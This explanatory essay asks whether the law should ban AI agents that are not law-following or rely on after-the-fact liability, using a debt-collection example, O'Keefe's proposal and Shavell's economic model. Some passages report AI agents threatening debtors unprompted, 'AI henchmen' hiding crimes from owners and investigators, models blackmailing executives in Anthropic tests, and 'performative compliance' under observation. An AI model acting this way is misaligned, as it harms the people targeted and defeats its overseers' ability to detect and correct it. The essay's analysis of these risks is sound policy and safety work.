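# Should private actors be barred from using AI agents that do not follow the law, or is enforcement after the fact enough?

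## AI agents, illegal acts and the two ways of enforcing the law

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, browsing, sending messages or spending money. An agent asked about flights can search the airlines' sites, pick a fare and pay, whereas a chatbot only produces text. Researchers still argue over where agency begins. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* loosely defines agents as systems that pursue complex goals in complex environments and plan and adapt on their own. In late 2026 such systems are ordinary commercial products. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points to the AI company Anthropic's Claude Code, which does work that companies used to give to skilled software engineers, and to other agents that research markets, build product prototypes, shop for households and arrange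 travel. Many of these agents need little human supervision.

Much of this work carries legal risk. Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describes a start-up founder who runs several agents without supervising them. One scrapes websites, possibly against their terms of service. Another searches patent databases for product ideas and may infringe someone's rights. Another writes forecasts for investors that may be optimistic enough to amount to fraud. These acts could be civil or criminal wrongs if a person did them.

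### A debt collector and its agent

Debt collection is a useful example because the rules on it are old and people often break them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, receives more fraud reports about debt collectors than about any other industry, according to the FTC's *Debt Collection*. The industry also already uses AI. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied calls to borrowers who had fallen behind and found AI callers substantially less effective than human ones. Developers are working to improve them. *Everyone is unique* (2026) introduced DebtGPT, an agent whose training rewards it for both the money it recovers in the long run and the debtor's experience of the conversation. A developer who cared only about the money could leave out the reward for the debtor's experience.

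Suppose a small agency uses an AI agent to collect overdue credit card and medical debts. The laboratory that built the agent is the developer. A software company licenses the agent from the laboratory and sells subscriptions to collectors. That company is the deployer, since it makes the agent available to others. Every morning a clerk at the agency uploads a list of debtors and types an instruction. The clerk is the user, and so is the agency, because the clerk works for it. The agency is also the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. One company can hold all of these roles, as the laboratory would if it used its own agent to collect its own unpaid invoices.

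(Lawyers have an older use of the word "agent". At common law an agency relationship exists only if both sides agree to it, as Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, sets out, so calling a piece of software an agent does not make it one in that sense.)

The agency can end up breaking the law in two ways. In the first, the owner orders the AI agent to tell everyone on the list that somebody will come to their house and hurt them unless they pay by Friday, and the agent sends the messages.

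In the second case, the owner tells the agent only to recover as much as possible by the end of the month, without mentioning threats. The agent tries different messages, the frightening ones bring in money, and by the second week it is telling debtors that somebody will come to their house and hurt them. Open-ended goals allow this because they don't specify what the agent may do to reach them. Kolt borrows an example from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months.

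The debtor reads the same message in both cases, but the owner's knowledge and intent differ, and much of the law depends on them. Real owners will not always fit clearly into one case or the other. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) quotes research on delegation by Nils Köbis, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, according to which people who delegate unethical acts mostly do not ask for them explicitly. They name the outcome they want and deliberately ignore the methods.

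### Why the law has to reach a human or a company

The agent itself cannot be held legally responsible for any of this. Legal duties fall on persons, meaning human beings or organisations, such as companies, that can hold rights and owe duties. AI systems are not legal persons under current US law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, compare demanding that AI systems follow the law to demanding it of cows or rocks, since at present no laws apply to them. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have also passed statutes that rule out AI personhood, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Punishing an agent would also be impractical, because it has no property of its own that a court could take and it cannot be imprisoned.

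Some scholars would change this. The AI Frontiers commentary opposes the state bans partly because a highly autonomous agent might do harm that nobody can trace to the fault of a particular human or company, and an agent with its own money would at least have something to lose. O'Keefe and colleagues propose a narrower change, making agents "legal actors" that owe duties but hold no rights. A judge could then find that an agent had broken the law, but somebody else would still have to pay.

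One company that tried to use its agent's lack of standing as an excuse lost in a Canadian small-claims case. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly said he could fly first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people, which the tribunal member took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. Nobody at Air Canada had ordered the false answer, so the case belongs with the second route. However, the decision concerned a chatbot and a few hundred dollars, so it is limited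 evidence of how a prosecution would go.

### Before the act and after it

A government can constrain the people behind an AI agent in two ways. Enforcement after the fact (*ex post*) means prosecution, lawsuits and penalties that follow a violation. Regulation in advance (*ex ante*) means rules that people must meet before they release or use an agent, whether or not any harm follows.

O'Keefe and colleagues use the example of driving, which most countries regulate both before and after the fact. A new driver needs a licence before driving alone, and an unlicensed driver breaks that rule even by driving perfectly. Someone who drives carelessly and injures a cyclist faces a lawsuit afterwards. A speeding ticket is also enforcement after the fact, even when nobody was hurt, because it punishes a violation that has already happened.

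If a frightened debtor sues the collection agency, that is enforcement after the fact. So is an investigation by a state attorney general. Attorneys general do not have to wait for AI statutes, because they already use consumer protection, privacy and professional licensing laws to police companies' AI, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026). Regulation in advance might require the software company, before it sells any subscriptions, to show a regulator that its agent refuses to threaten debtors.

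### What makes an act a crime

Most crimes require both a voluntary act and a mental state, called *mens rea*. Convulsions and movements during sleep do not count as voluntary. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, defines four grades of mental state. A person acts *purposely* if they aim for the result, *knowingly* if they are aware of what they are doing or practically certain of the result, *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a serious risk, and *negligently* if they miss a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The prosecutor must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt.

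The threats in the example closely match a federal crime. Under the U.S. Code's *Collection of extensions of credit by extortionate means* (2020), anyone who "knowingly participates in any way" in using extortionate means, which include threats of violence, to collect a debt faces a fine, up to 20 years in prison, or both. An owner who ordered the threats knowingly took part in them, even if software wrote them.

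An owner who asked only for results, and had no idea what the agent was sending, did not participate knowingly. Some philosophers and lawyers would say that the agent had something like an intention, because it followed a plan towards an end, but a prosecutor still cannot charge it with a crime. The same message can therefore be a serious felony on the first route and no one's crime on the second. An owner who deliberately avoids learning the truth is an intermediate case. American courts often treat such avoidance as knowledge, but the prosecutor must prove that the owner suspected what was going on and took care not to find out.

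Some rules apply regardless of anyone's state of mind. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act is a 1977 federal law on how collection agencies may treat people who owe personal debts. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, in *Fair Debt Collection Practices Act*, lists credit card accounts and medical bills among the debts it covers. The Act's section on abuse, the U.S. Code's *Harassment or abuse* (2023), bars a collector from conduct "the natural consequence of which" is to harass, oppress or abuse anyone, and lists threats of violence as an example. The CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, tells debtors that a collector also may not falsely claim that they will be arrested. Because the test is what the conduct naturally leads to, the agency is exposed to liability on both routes. It has a defence if it can show that the violation was an unintentional error and that it maintained reasonable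 procedures to prevent such errors, which in practice would mean showing how it supervised the agent.

### Who pays, and on what ground

Civil liability is liability to the person who suffered the wrong. The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial. Moffatt, for example, had to show that his account was more likely than not to be true. If the owner ordered the threats, the civil case is simple because, as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan note, a user who intentionally uses an AI system to commit a legal wrong is generally liable for it. The theories below matter most when nobody ordered the wrongful act.

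*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The debtor would have to show that the agency owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that she suffered damage as a result. The argument would be about supervision, including whether anyone tested the agent, read its messages or followed up the first complaint. O'Keefe and colleagues draw a comparison with an employer who puts a worker with known dangerous tendencies in a position to hurt people. One obstacle is that there is generally no duty to avoid accidentally causing purely financial loss, as opposed to injury or property damage, and a debtor frightened into paying $400 she did not owe has suffered mainly financial loss. Moffatt recovered a financial loss because his case fitted a recognised exception for careless false statements on which a customer reasonably relies.

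*Product liability* falls on those who make or sell a defective product, so it would let the debtor sue the software company or the laboratory rather than the agency. American law has not settled whether an AI system counts as a product, a service or something else.

*Strict liability* is liability for harm even where the defendant took reasonable care. Courts traditionally apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. An agent that writes to debtors would fit poorly in that category, though an agent that controls a power grid might fit better.

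*Vicarious liability* makes one party liable for another's wrong. An employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence or assault) that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer hired and trained carefully. The doctrine seems to suit enforcement after the fact, and several scholars have proposed extending it to AI agents. But because the doctrine requires the employee to have committed a tort, a court that applied it to software would first have to hold that the software's behaviour was tortious, although the software owes no duties to anyone.

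Courts and regulators can also respond to the wrong in different ways. *Damages* go to the victim and aim to put them in the position they would have been in without the wrong. Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between what he paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost, plus interest and fees. A *fine* goes to the state, and nobody has to calculate a loss first. An *injunction* orders someone to do something or to stop doing it. It compensates nobody, but it is the only one of the three that will stop the agency from sending more messages.

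Such orders can even close a business. In May 2025 the FTC announced a proposed final order banning a collector, Global Circulation Inc., after accusing it of using threats of arrest, lawsuits and wage garnishment to make people pay debts they did not owe, according to Goodwin's *Debt Collection and Debt Settlement* (2026). The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Blocks Avon Debt Collector From Operating In Massachusetts* (2026) records that in September 2026 the attorney general blocked another collector from operating in the state and secured more than $50 million in debt relief. Each ban applies to one firm and came after officials had accused that firm of breaking the law.

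### The question

A ban on AI agents that do not follow the law would apply to everyone, including firms that have never threatened anybody, because it would depend on how the agent is designed. A law-following agent is one that its developer has designed to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. In the example, it would refuse an order to send the threats (the first route) and would not decide to send them on its own (the second).

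Legislators could ban developing, possessing, deploying or using such agents, the four options O'Keefe and colleagues list. A ban on developing them would apply to the laboratory. A ban on possessing them would apply to anyone who holds a copy, even an unused one. A ban on deploying them would stop the software company from selling subscriptions. A ban on using them would put the agency in violation as soon as its clerk typed an instruction, whatever the instruction was. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, who want law-following agents in government, hesitate to support such a ban for private people and companies because they expect law enforcement and civil suits to restrain private users significantly.

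The law could forbid private people and companies to develop, possess, deploy or use AI agents that are not law-following, before any particular agent has done anything wrong. The question is whether it should, or whether prosecution, lawsuits and penalties after a violation are enough of a restraint, both when the user orders the illegal act and when nobody does.

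## The proposal for law-following agents and its doubts about private actors

Cullen O'Keefe first set out the idea of law-following AI in 2022, in four blog posts written in a personal capacity while he worked at the AI company OpenAI. He described a system that rigorously complies with a defined set of human laws, even if its principal does not want it to or breaking them would be useful. An agent that was unsure of the law would consult a "Counselor", either a human lawyer or another AI system, about how a fair legal process would turn out if everyone knew all the relevant facts. The assumption that everyone knows the facts matters because an agent that only tries to keep its principal out of trouble could hide them.

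*Law-Following AI 4* (O'Keefe, 2022) argues against relying on vicarious liability to keep agents lawful. If the principal has to pay for the agent's wrongs, an agent that serves its principal should count that payment as a cost. But it can lower that cost either by obeying the law or by hiding its violations, and hiding them may often be cheaper.

Suppose threats would bring the debt collection agency an extra $10,000, but it would lose $50,000 in court if they were traced to it. If the chance of that is 30%, the expected cost is $15,000, and an agent that serves only the agency's interests will not send them. If the agent can cut the chance to 10% by using anonymous accounts and deleting its records, the expected cost falls to $5,000 and the threats become profitable. An agent that rules out illegal threats would not send them in either case.

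O'Keefe also noted that scholars disagree about whether vicarious liability covers AI systems at all. Relying on the employer's liability alone, he argued, would leave software less constrained than a person in the same job, because a human employee who breaks the law is usually liable alongside the employer and software is not. The argument he found most decisive was that the principal's liability can affect an agent's choices only if the agent already works out whether an act would be unlawful. A developer who has built an agent that can do this may as well have it follow the law, rather than use that ability only to predict its principal's liability.

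This last argument is convincing about how to build an agent, but it doesn't address which agent to buy. A collection agency that expects to be liable for its agent's threats has a reason to choose one that refuses to make them. O'Keefe and colleagues later acknowledged that liability would give principals some incentive to do this, and presented their proposal as a complement to liability.

### Who would want an AI henchman

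O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its principal and has no built-in legal limits. It will still obey the law much of the time. They compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because getting stopped with drugs in the car would be far worse than arriving late. But it has no reason to obey when its principal would gain from a violation.

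They also think AI henchmen would be harder to catch than human accomplices. An AI henchman has no motive to testify in exchange for a lighter sentence, as a human accomplice might. Its owner could erase its memory, and it could work from another country behind software that hides who is operating it. It might even conceal its crimes from its owner, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. This would appeal to an owner who asks only for results, since he would profit from the crimes and keep his defence.

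O'Keefe and colleagues expect a market for agents that do not follow the law, because every built-in legal limit is a "tax on the principal's goals". Most people would be horrified to learn that their agent had seriously hurt someone for their benefit, but many might not mind if it broke the law in minor ways. So far, however, the large developers have favored legal limits. OpenAI's published rules for its models require them to comply with applicable laws, and Anthropic has trained its models to avoid helping with illegal activity. O'Keefe and colleagues take this as a sign that law-following agents are commercially viable, but say it is unclear how well the models comply.

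One of the proposal's two hypothetical crimes involves private actors. A gang tells its AI agent to find and extort people in an online chat group who have just made money on cryptocurrency. The agent picks a 16-year-old whose $1,000 holding is now worth over $100,000, works out his real name from data that brokers sell, and threatens to send fabricated images of him to people he knows. He pays $90,000, which the agent passes to the gang through a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Existing criminal law plainly applies to the gang's members because they ordered the crime, but finding them is difficult.

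### Private and government principals

O'Keefe and his co-authors published two texts on the proposal in 2025, and they differ in emphasis. In a May essay for the legal website Lawfare, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan thought it obviously better for private actors' AI agents to follow the law, but they hesitated to support a ban on agents that don't, because law enforcement and civil suits "can likely provide a significant guardrail". They were firm in demanding that AI agents follow the law when they carry out surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, law enforcement or imprisonment for the government. Congress could enforce this by funding the government's AI agents only if they follow the law.

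In the longer Fordham Law Review article, O'Keefe and colleagues are less confident about enforcement after the fact. They "would resist any suggestion" that sanctions afterwards are sufficient, and they give four reasons.

- Violations may be hard or expensive to *detect*, especially as agents become better at deception. This applies to private and government agents alike. A debtor who receives a threat knows about it, but a firm whose rival's agent has copied its customer list may never find out.
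- *Causation* may be hard to prove, again for both kinds of principal. The problem is worse when nobody ordered the act, because there is no instruction to show to the court.
- A company may be *judgment-proof*, meaning that it has too few assets to pay. This is mainly a problem with private actors, since a government can usually pay if a court is able to make it.
- *Immunities* protect the government and its officials from many lawsuits, and governments often pay the damages that courts award against their officials. This applies only to the government.

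The authors call the last reason the most important for their purposes, but only the other three apply to private actors. The two texts are compatible, because enforcement can be a significant guardrail and still be insufficient. But neither shows how far enforcement falls short for private actors, and the case for a ban depends on that.

A prison example shows why government differs from private actors. A prisoner will lose some of his eyesight unless he takes a medicine every day for a month. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note telling the prison pharmacy to stop the medicine. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under Section 1983, a federal statute that allows suits against state officials who violate constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, there is no "person" to sue under the statute. The medical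 staff are not liable because the agent deceived them, and the state in the example is immune, so the prisoner gets nothing. If the same agent had run a private hospital, a patient could at least have sued the hospital, which would ordinarily have no such immunity.

O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need the cooperation of soldiers, police and civil servants, who may refuse because they fear prosecution or think the order is wrong. Replacing them with AI henchmen would remove that obstacle. A private firm that replaces its staff loses a similar but smaller check, since a human debt collector can report the boss or refuse to make a threat. But the police and courts are still outside the firm's control, whereas a government that abuses its power may control them.

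Some of the article's arguments do apply to the private sector. American law already requires companies, which are also artificial actors, to be law-abiding to some extent by design. States grant charters only for lawful purposes, and a director who intentionally makes a company break the law breaches a duty to the company. Courts can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law. O'Keefe and colleagues see a similar case for requiring the principals of AI agents to show that their agents follow the law. But the comparison better supports a duty to design agents to follow the law than a check before release. Nobody tests a new company's honesty before registering it, and dissolution comes only after the illegal conduct, as O'Keefe and colleagues note.

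They also argue that law-following agents would need less policing, because a state that could trust privately owned agents would have less reason to search and monitor their owners. But they worry that making developers prove their agents safe to a regulator before release could seriously restrict innovation and personal liberty, and that strict limits on who may possess powerful agents could create risks of their own. A lighter rule might only make developers disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so. They conclude that they are "uncertain" which rules to impose on private actors in advance, and that nobody can settle the matter without more specific proposals.

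### Four sample duties

O'Keefe and colleagues give four sample duties that such proposals could include, one for each stage of an agent's life cycle. They don't recommend all four together.

| Who has the duty | Sample duty | What a claimant or prosecutor must show |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Take reasonable care that the agent is law-following | That the developer was careless |
| Possessor | Do not knowingly possess an agent that is not law-following, with some exceptions | That the possessor knew what kind of agent it was |
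| Deployer | Strict liability if the agent is not law-following | Only that the agent is not law-following |
| User | Liability for knowingly using an agent that is not law-following | That the user knew what kind of agent it was |

Under the user's duty, the collection agency owner who asked only for results would be liable if he knew the agent had no legal limits, even if he knew nothing of the threats. An advertisement promising that the agent never refuses an order might help prove that he knew. An owner who bought his subscription without asking any questions would still escape liability. The debtor would then have to turn to the software company, which would be strictly liable as the deployer.

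A government could enforce each duty before or after a violation, so a ban need not require inspection before release. A law could forbid the use of AI agents that do not follow the law and leave prosecutors to punish those who used one, much as a building's owner may face penalties for ignoring rules on access for disabled people. O'Keefe and colleagues think advance checks make more sense for developers than for ordinary users, because there are few developers and they can more easily bear the cost.

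They list a range of rules for enforcement after the fact as well. One of the milder rules would treat developing, possessing, deploying or using a henchman as automatically a failure to take reasonable care, so that whoever did it would have to pay for any resulting injury. Existing negligence law may already go some way towards this. Legislators or courts could also let victims recover purely financial losses when an agent acted unlawfully, which would help the debtor frightened into paying $400 she did not owe. Other options are stricter:

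- making the principal strictly liable for the agent's "torts", as an employer is for an employee's;
- awarding punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, against a developer that recklessly failed to make its agent law-following;
- imposing civil penalties when a henchman breaks the law, even if it harms nobody.

For government agents, Congress could create a new right to sue the federal government. Private law could also let people cancel contracts that a henchman induced them to sign, which would take away the principal's gain without anyone having to calculate damages.

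Most of these rules would strengthen enforcement against private actors without banning anything. They work best when nobody ordered the illegal act, because existing law has the most gaps there. They would do less about the extortion gang, whose members are already guilty of serious crimes and have taken care not to be found.

### The Cambridge workshop

More than forty scholars, mainly from law and computer science, discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge on 6–8 August 2025. They disagreed about how far liability would restrain private actors. According to the Institute for Law & AI, which hosted the workshop, some thought that rules adapted from employers' or corporate liability could give private companies adequate incentives. Others pointed out that markets and existing law already constrain these companies.

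The sceptics doubted, among other things, that insurers would push their customers to behave more safely. It may also be unjust to hold a user fully responsible when the agent carries out an innocuous order by criminal means, because the agent has in a sense behaved much worse than the user. This objection to the stricter rules above applies only when nobody ordered the crime. A legislature could still make users pay for everything, but some of them would have done little wrong.

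Participants also discussed proposals for judging an agent's own conduct. Under one, an agent behaves unreasonably if its injury rate exceeds the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same activity. Under another, a court would assess both the agent and its developer, and would demand less care of the developer the more reasonably the agent had behaved. Courts could use tests like these to establish the wrongful act that employers' liability depends on.

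Participants disagreed much less about government. Few disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. The workshop therefore supports the authors' decision to start with government, but it does little to resolve their doubts about private actors.

### Agents as legal actors

The proposal to make AI agents "legal actors", with duties but no rights, rests on the argument that an entity can have one without the other. The law already protects small children and people in comas while imposing fewer duties on them than on competent adults, or none. AI agents would be the reverse case, because they can read the law and adjust their behavior. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a knife that could detect that it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade. It would seem reasonable to require this knife to retract, even though nobody blames an ordinary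 knife for a stabbing.

People disagree about whether software can have the mental states that many legal duties require, and the authors suggest several ways to deal with this. Courts already infer human intent from evidence, and they could infer an agent's intent from its instructions, its training and the information it had. They could also read its chain of thought, the intermediate text that many models write before they act, although this doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision. Another option is to drop the mental element and ask whether the agent did the forbidden thing in circumstances where a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm. An agent that threatened debtors would fail that test even if it had no mental states.

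None of this would show that the agency's owner knew about the threats. Holding him liable would still require a rule that attributes the agent's violation to him, such as employers' liability.

A simpler alternative is to treat an agent as breaking the law whenever a human who did the same thing would break it. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this the "fictive approach" and prefers giving agents real legal duties. He argues that future agents may do things no human could, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once, so judges would have to ask whether a human with those abilities would have broken the law. The fictive approach also can't handle laws written only for AI agents, because no human could violate them. Finally, real duties would supply the wrongful act that employers' liability requires, though he admits that courts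 could use the fiction for this too.

His reasons are stronger for the future than for the cases courts are likely to see first. If an agent threatens a debtor, for example, a court can easily compare the threat with one made by a human. As Kolt points out, agents will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal classification. Legislators could probably rely on the fictive approach alone to forbid private actors to use AI henchmen, by defining a law-following agent as one that avoids acts that would be illegal for a human.

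Critics raised two kinds of objection to treating AI agents as legal actors. Some worry that blaming the agent shields the people who built it. This worry came up repeatedly at the Cambridge workshop, although the original article had already responded to it. The article argues that calling an agent an actor describes more accurately what its developer has done, which is to create and direct a new kind of actor, and that developers and principals should have their own duty to make sure the agent follows the law. If agents had no duties, a company could escape rules that would have bound a human employee by giving the job to software. The article's response works if legislators impose both sets of duties, but if they impose duties only on the agent, the critics are right, because the agent can't pay.

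*Operational Agency* (2026) goes further. It treats agency without personhood as a break with core legal doctrines and proposes a legal fiction for tracing culpability to human actors, while AI systems remain property with no duties of their own.

The opposite objection is that an entity can't have duties without at least some rights. To decide fairly whether an agent broke the law, a court might have to give it a lawyer, an appeal and defences that depend on having rights. The Institute for Law & AI's proceedings, which O'Keefe and two of his three co-authors on the article helped to write, respond that this "seems correct" but that agents could still have far fewer rights than most legal persons. The article acknowledges that enslaved people are the historical example of beings with legal duties and no rights, and rejects slavery as a model.

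### Whether developers can build one

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) thinks the legal part of the proposal is the easy part. Spain already recognises "entities without legal personality", which include investment funds and associations of flat owners. These entities have their own tax numbers, can hold separate assets and can be sued in their own name. Britain's authorised unit trusts, a type of investment fund, are similar. A legislature could treat an AI agent the same way and require money, such as part of the revenue it earns, to be set aside to meet claims against it. A debtor could then recover from this money even if the collection agency had no assets. Regulators authorise such investment funds before they operate and can suspend them afterwards, so the model combines enforcement before and after the fact.

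Hernandez Delgado's main objection is technical. The article presents alignment with the law as especially feasible, and as more legitimate than alignment with moral values that developers choose. (Alignment means getting an AI system to act within the constraints people set for it.) She largely accepts that the law is a more legitimate target but finds no technical reason to think it is an easier one. She thinks the hard part is making an agent reliably follow any constraint. In tests by Anthropic that she cites, models in simulated companies blackmailed executives although nobody had told them to, and explicit prohibitions only partly reduced the behaviour. An agent might obey the law while it appears to be under observation and behave differently later, which she calls "performative compliance".

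The evidence she cites is more encouraging about illegal orders. In a 2025 study, researchers gave eight language models 322 requests designed to elicit violations of the laws of war, and most of the models refused more than 90% of them. The requests were blunt, so the results show little about users who disguise what they want. But they suggest that developers may find it easier to build an agent that refuses the owner's order to threaten debtors than one that never makes threats on its own. This is a problem for the proposal as applied to private actors, because existing law already deals fairly well with owners who give such orders but leaves a gap when the agent makes threats without being told to.

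Hernandez Delgado also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may look for the closest alternative that the wording does not forbid. The collection agent, for example, might stop threatening violence and find another way to frighten people. An agent that follows the spirit has to work out the law's purpose, which in her view brings back the disputes about values that the proposal was meant to avoid.

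In partial reply, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent could often act on its prediction of how a court would rule, assuming no bribed judges or hidden evidence. Courts already consider a law's purpose as well as its wording. When people disagree about the result, the law has an accepted procedure for settling it, which ethics lacks. This doesn't solve the problem of reliability. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current techniques give no strong guarantee that advanced agents will follow the law, even when developers train them to.

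If nobody can build an agent that is certain to follow the law, a ban on all others would forbid every agent, so legislators would have to accept agents that follow the law well enough. The proposal already allows for some imperfection, since it does not require obedience to every law and would let an agent take some legal risks. Hernandez Delgado compares a law-following agent to a professional who is generally law-abiding but commits occasional violations. A collection agency's approved agent could still threaten a debtor, and the debtor would still need someone to sue.

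## When the threat of liability deters: an economic model

By the time a debtor can sue over a threat, she has already received it. Lawsuits protect her beforehand only if the collection agency and its suppliers expect to pay for such threats and take precautions to avoid it. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out in the 1980s when that expectation is strong enough. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared lawsuits after an accident with safety rules that apply in advance. Four factors decide which works better:

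- whether private parties or the regulator know more about the risk;
- whether the party that causes harm can pay for it;
- whether that party might escape a lawsuit;
- how much each system costs to run.

Shavell's examples in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) illustrate these factors. A man who cuts down a tree in his garden knows better than any official whether it might hit the neighbour's garage. He can probably pay for the damage, and the neighbour knows whom to sue, so liability is enough. With asbestos, by contrast, regulators may understand the medical risk better than the company does, the harm may exceed everything the company owns, and a worker with lung cancer may be unable to prove what caused it. Shavell thinks it makes sense to regulate such hazards in advance.

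Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because a court acts only after somebody has suffered harm, while a regulator also has to check firms that never harm anyone. In a later paper, *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell adds that courts should therefore examine conduct in more detail than regulators do.

A debt collector's AI agent resembles the tree in some ways and asbestos in others. The agency knows its debtors and what it told the agent to do, but the laboratory probably knows more about how the agent behaves when it is told only to collect as much as possible. A debtor knows she has been threatened, but she may be unable to trace an anonymous message. A small agency may also have too few assets to pay damages.

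Using an AI agent also changes whom the law can deter. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an agent built only to do what its principal intends does not, by default, fear prison, a lost reputation or unpleasant lawsuits as a human would. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling human agents, will work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. So the threat of punishment has to deter the people who build, supply and use the agent.

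### When a firm takes care

Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the probability of harm by Δ*p*. The harm, if it happens, is *h*. The firm's assets are *y*, and *q* is the chance that a court holds the firm liable once the harm has happened. Under strict liability, a firm that cares only about money takes the precaution if

*c* < Δ*p* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. (Shavell lets the firm choose any level of care, but the calculation is the same for a single precaution that the firm either takes or doesn't.)

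Suppose a software company supplies an AI agent to debt collectors. Each year there is a 1% chance that the agent, without anyone telling it to, will frighten thousands of people into paying a total of $10 million they do not owe. The company could test and monitor the agent for $40,000 a year, which would cut the chance to 0.2% and the expected harm from $100,000 to $20,000 a year. The precaution would prevent $80,000 of expected harm for $40,000, so the company ought to take it.

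A company that can pay $10 million and is sure to be caught will take the precaution, because this saves it the full $80,000 in expected liability. If the chance of liability is only 40%, the company saves 0.8% × 0.4 × $10 million, or $32,000, which is less than the precaution costs, so it doesn't take it. A company that is sure to be caught but has assets of only $4 million also saves $32,000, because it can't lose more than it owns, so it doesn't take the precaution either. A company with $4 million and a 40% chance of liability would save just $12,800.

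In this example, a company takes care only if *q* times the smaller of the harm and its assets exceeds $5 million. Even a company that could pay the full $10 million will skip the precaution unless it is more likely than not to lose in court.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyses what happens when a firm can't pay. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of liability like one that causes $30,000. As a result, people take too little care and engage in activities they should avoid. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because most of those losses would fall on others. Similarly, a small software company might offer an agent for work that a richer competitor would consider too risky. Its owners can make the problem worse by paying out the profits every year, leaving little for a court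 to take.

The problem is smaller under negligence than under strict liability. A firm that takes reasonable care isn't liable for negligence even if harm follows, so taking care eliminates its expected liability rather than only reducing it. In the example, the threshold falls from $5 million to $4 million. A company with assets of $4.5 million that is sure to be caught saves $45,000 by taking care under negligence, but only $36,000 under strict liability. This counts against making deployers strictly liable, as one of O'Keefe and colleagues' sample duties would. But a victim who must prove carelessness is more likely to lose, which lowers *q*. For AI agents, the lower *q* may well matter more than the lower threshold, since the company holds most of the evidence.

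### Multiplying the damages

If courts hold only some violators liable, they can make those violators pay more. Multiplying damages by 1/*q*, where *q* is the probability of liability, makes the average payment equal the harm. If *q* is 40%, the multiplier is 2.5, so a company that causes $10 million of harm would owe $25 million. Its saving from taking care then returns to $80,000, provided it can pay the full $25 million.

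| Chance of liability | Company's assets | Damages | Saving from care | Takes care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | $10 million or more | $10 million | $80,000 | Yes |
| 40% | $10 million | $10 million | $32,000 | No |
| Certain | $4 million | $10 million | $32,000 | No |
| 40% | $25 million | $25 million | $80,000 | Yes |
| 40% | $10 million | $25 million | $32,000 | No |
| Certain | $4 million | $25 million | $32,000 | No |

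The multiplier does not change the incentives of the company with $4 million, which could not pay even the original damages. Nor does it change those of a company with $10 million and a 40% chance of liability, since that company already stood to lose everything. At 40%, a company needs more than $12.5 million for multiplied damages to give it enough reason to take care. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that scholars have often used one name for both defendants who escape liability and defendants who can't pay. It helps to distinguish the two problems because their remedies differ.

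Courts would also have to know *q*, but nobody has a good count of unnoticed violations. If agents become better at hiding their violations, the right multiplier will rise and become harder to estimate.

The analysis so far concerns an owner deciding whether to pay for precautions against an agent that breaks the law unbidden. An owner who orders the agent to make threats instead weighs the money they will bring in against the penalty and his chance of being caught. Prison can deter him even if he has no money. Shavell lists criminal punishment among the remedies for the judgment-proof problem, though he notes that it is costly for society. Prison mainly restrains owners who give the order, since most crimes require knowledge or intent. Deterrence of crimes that users order therefore fails mostly because they are unlikely to be caught. When nobody ordered the violation, deterrence can fail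 because liability is too unlikely, because the defendant has too few assets, or both.

### The cost of one rule for everyone

A rule set in advance avoids both problems if the government enforces it, because the company has to take the precaution whether or not a court would later make it pay. But in Shavell's model, the regulator can't see how much risk each party creates, so it has to set one standard for everyone. Low-risk parties then spend too much on care, and high-risk parties spend too little.

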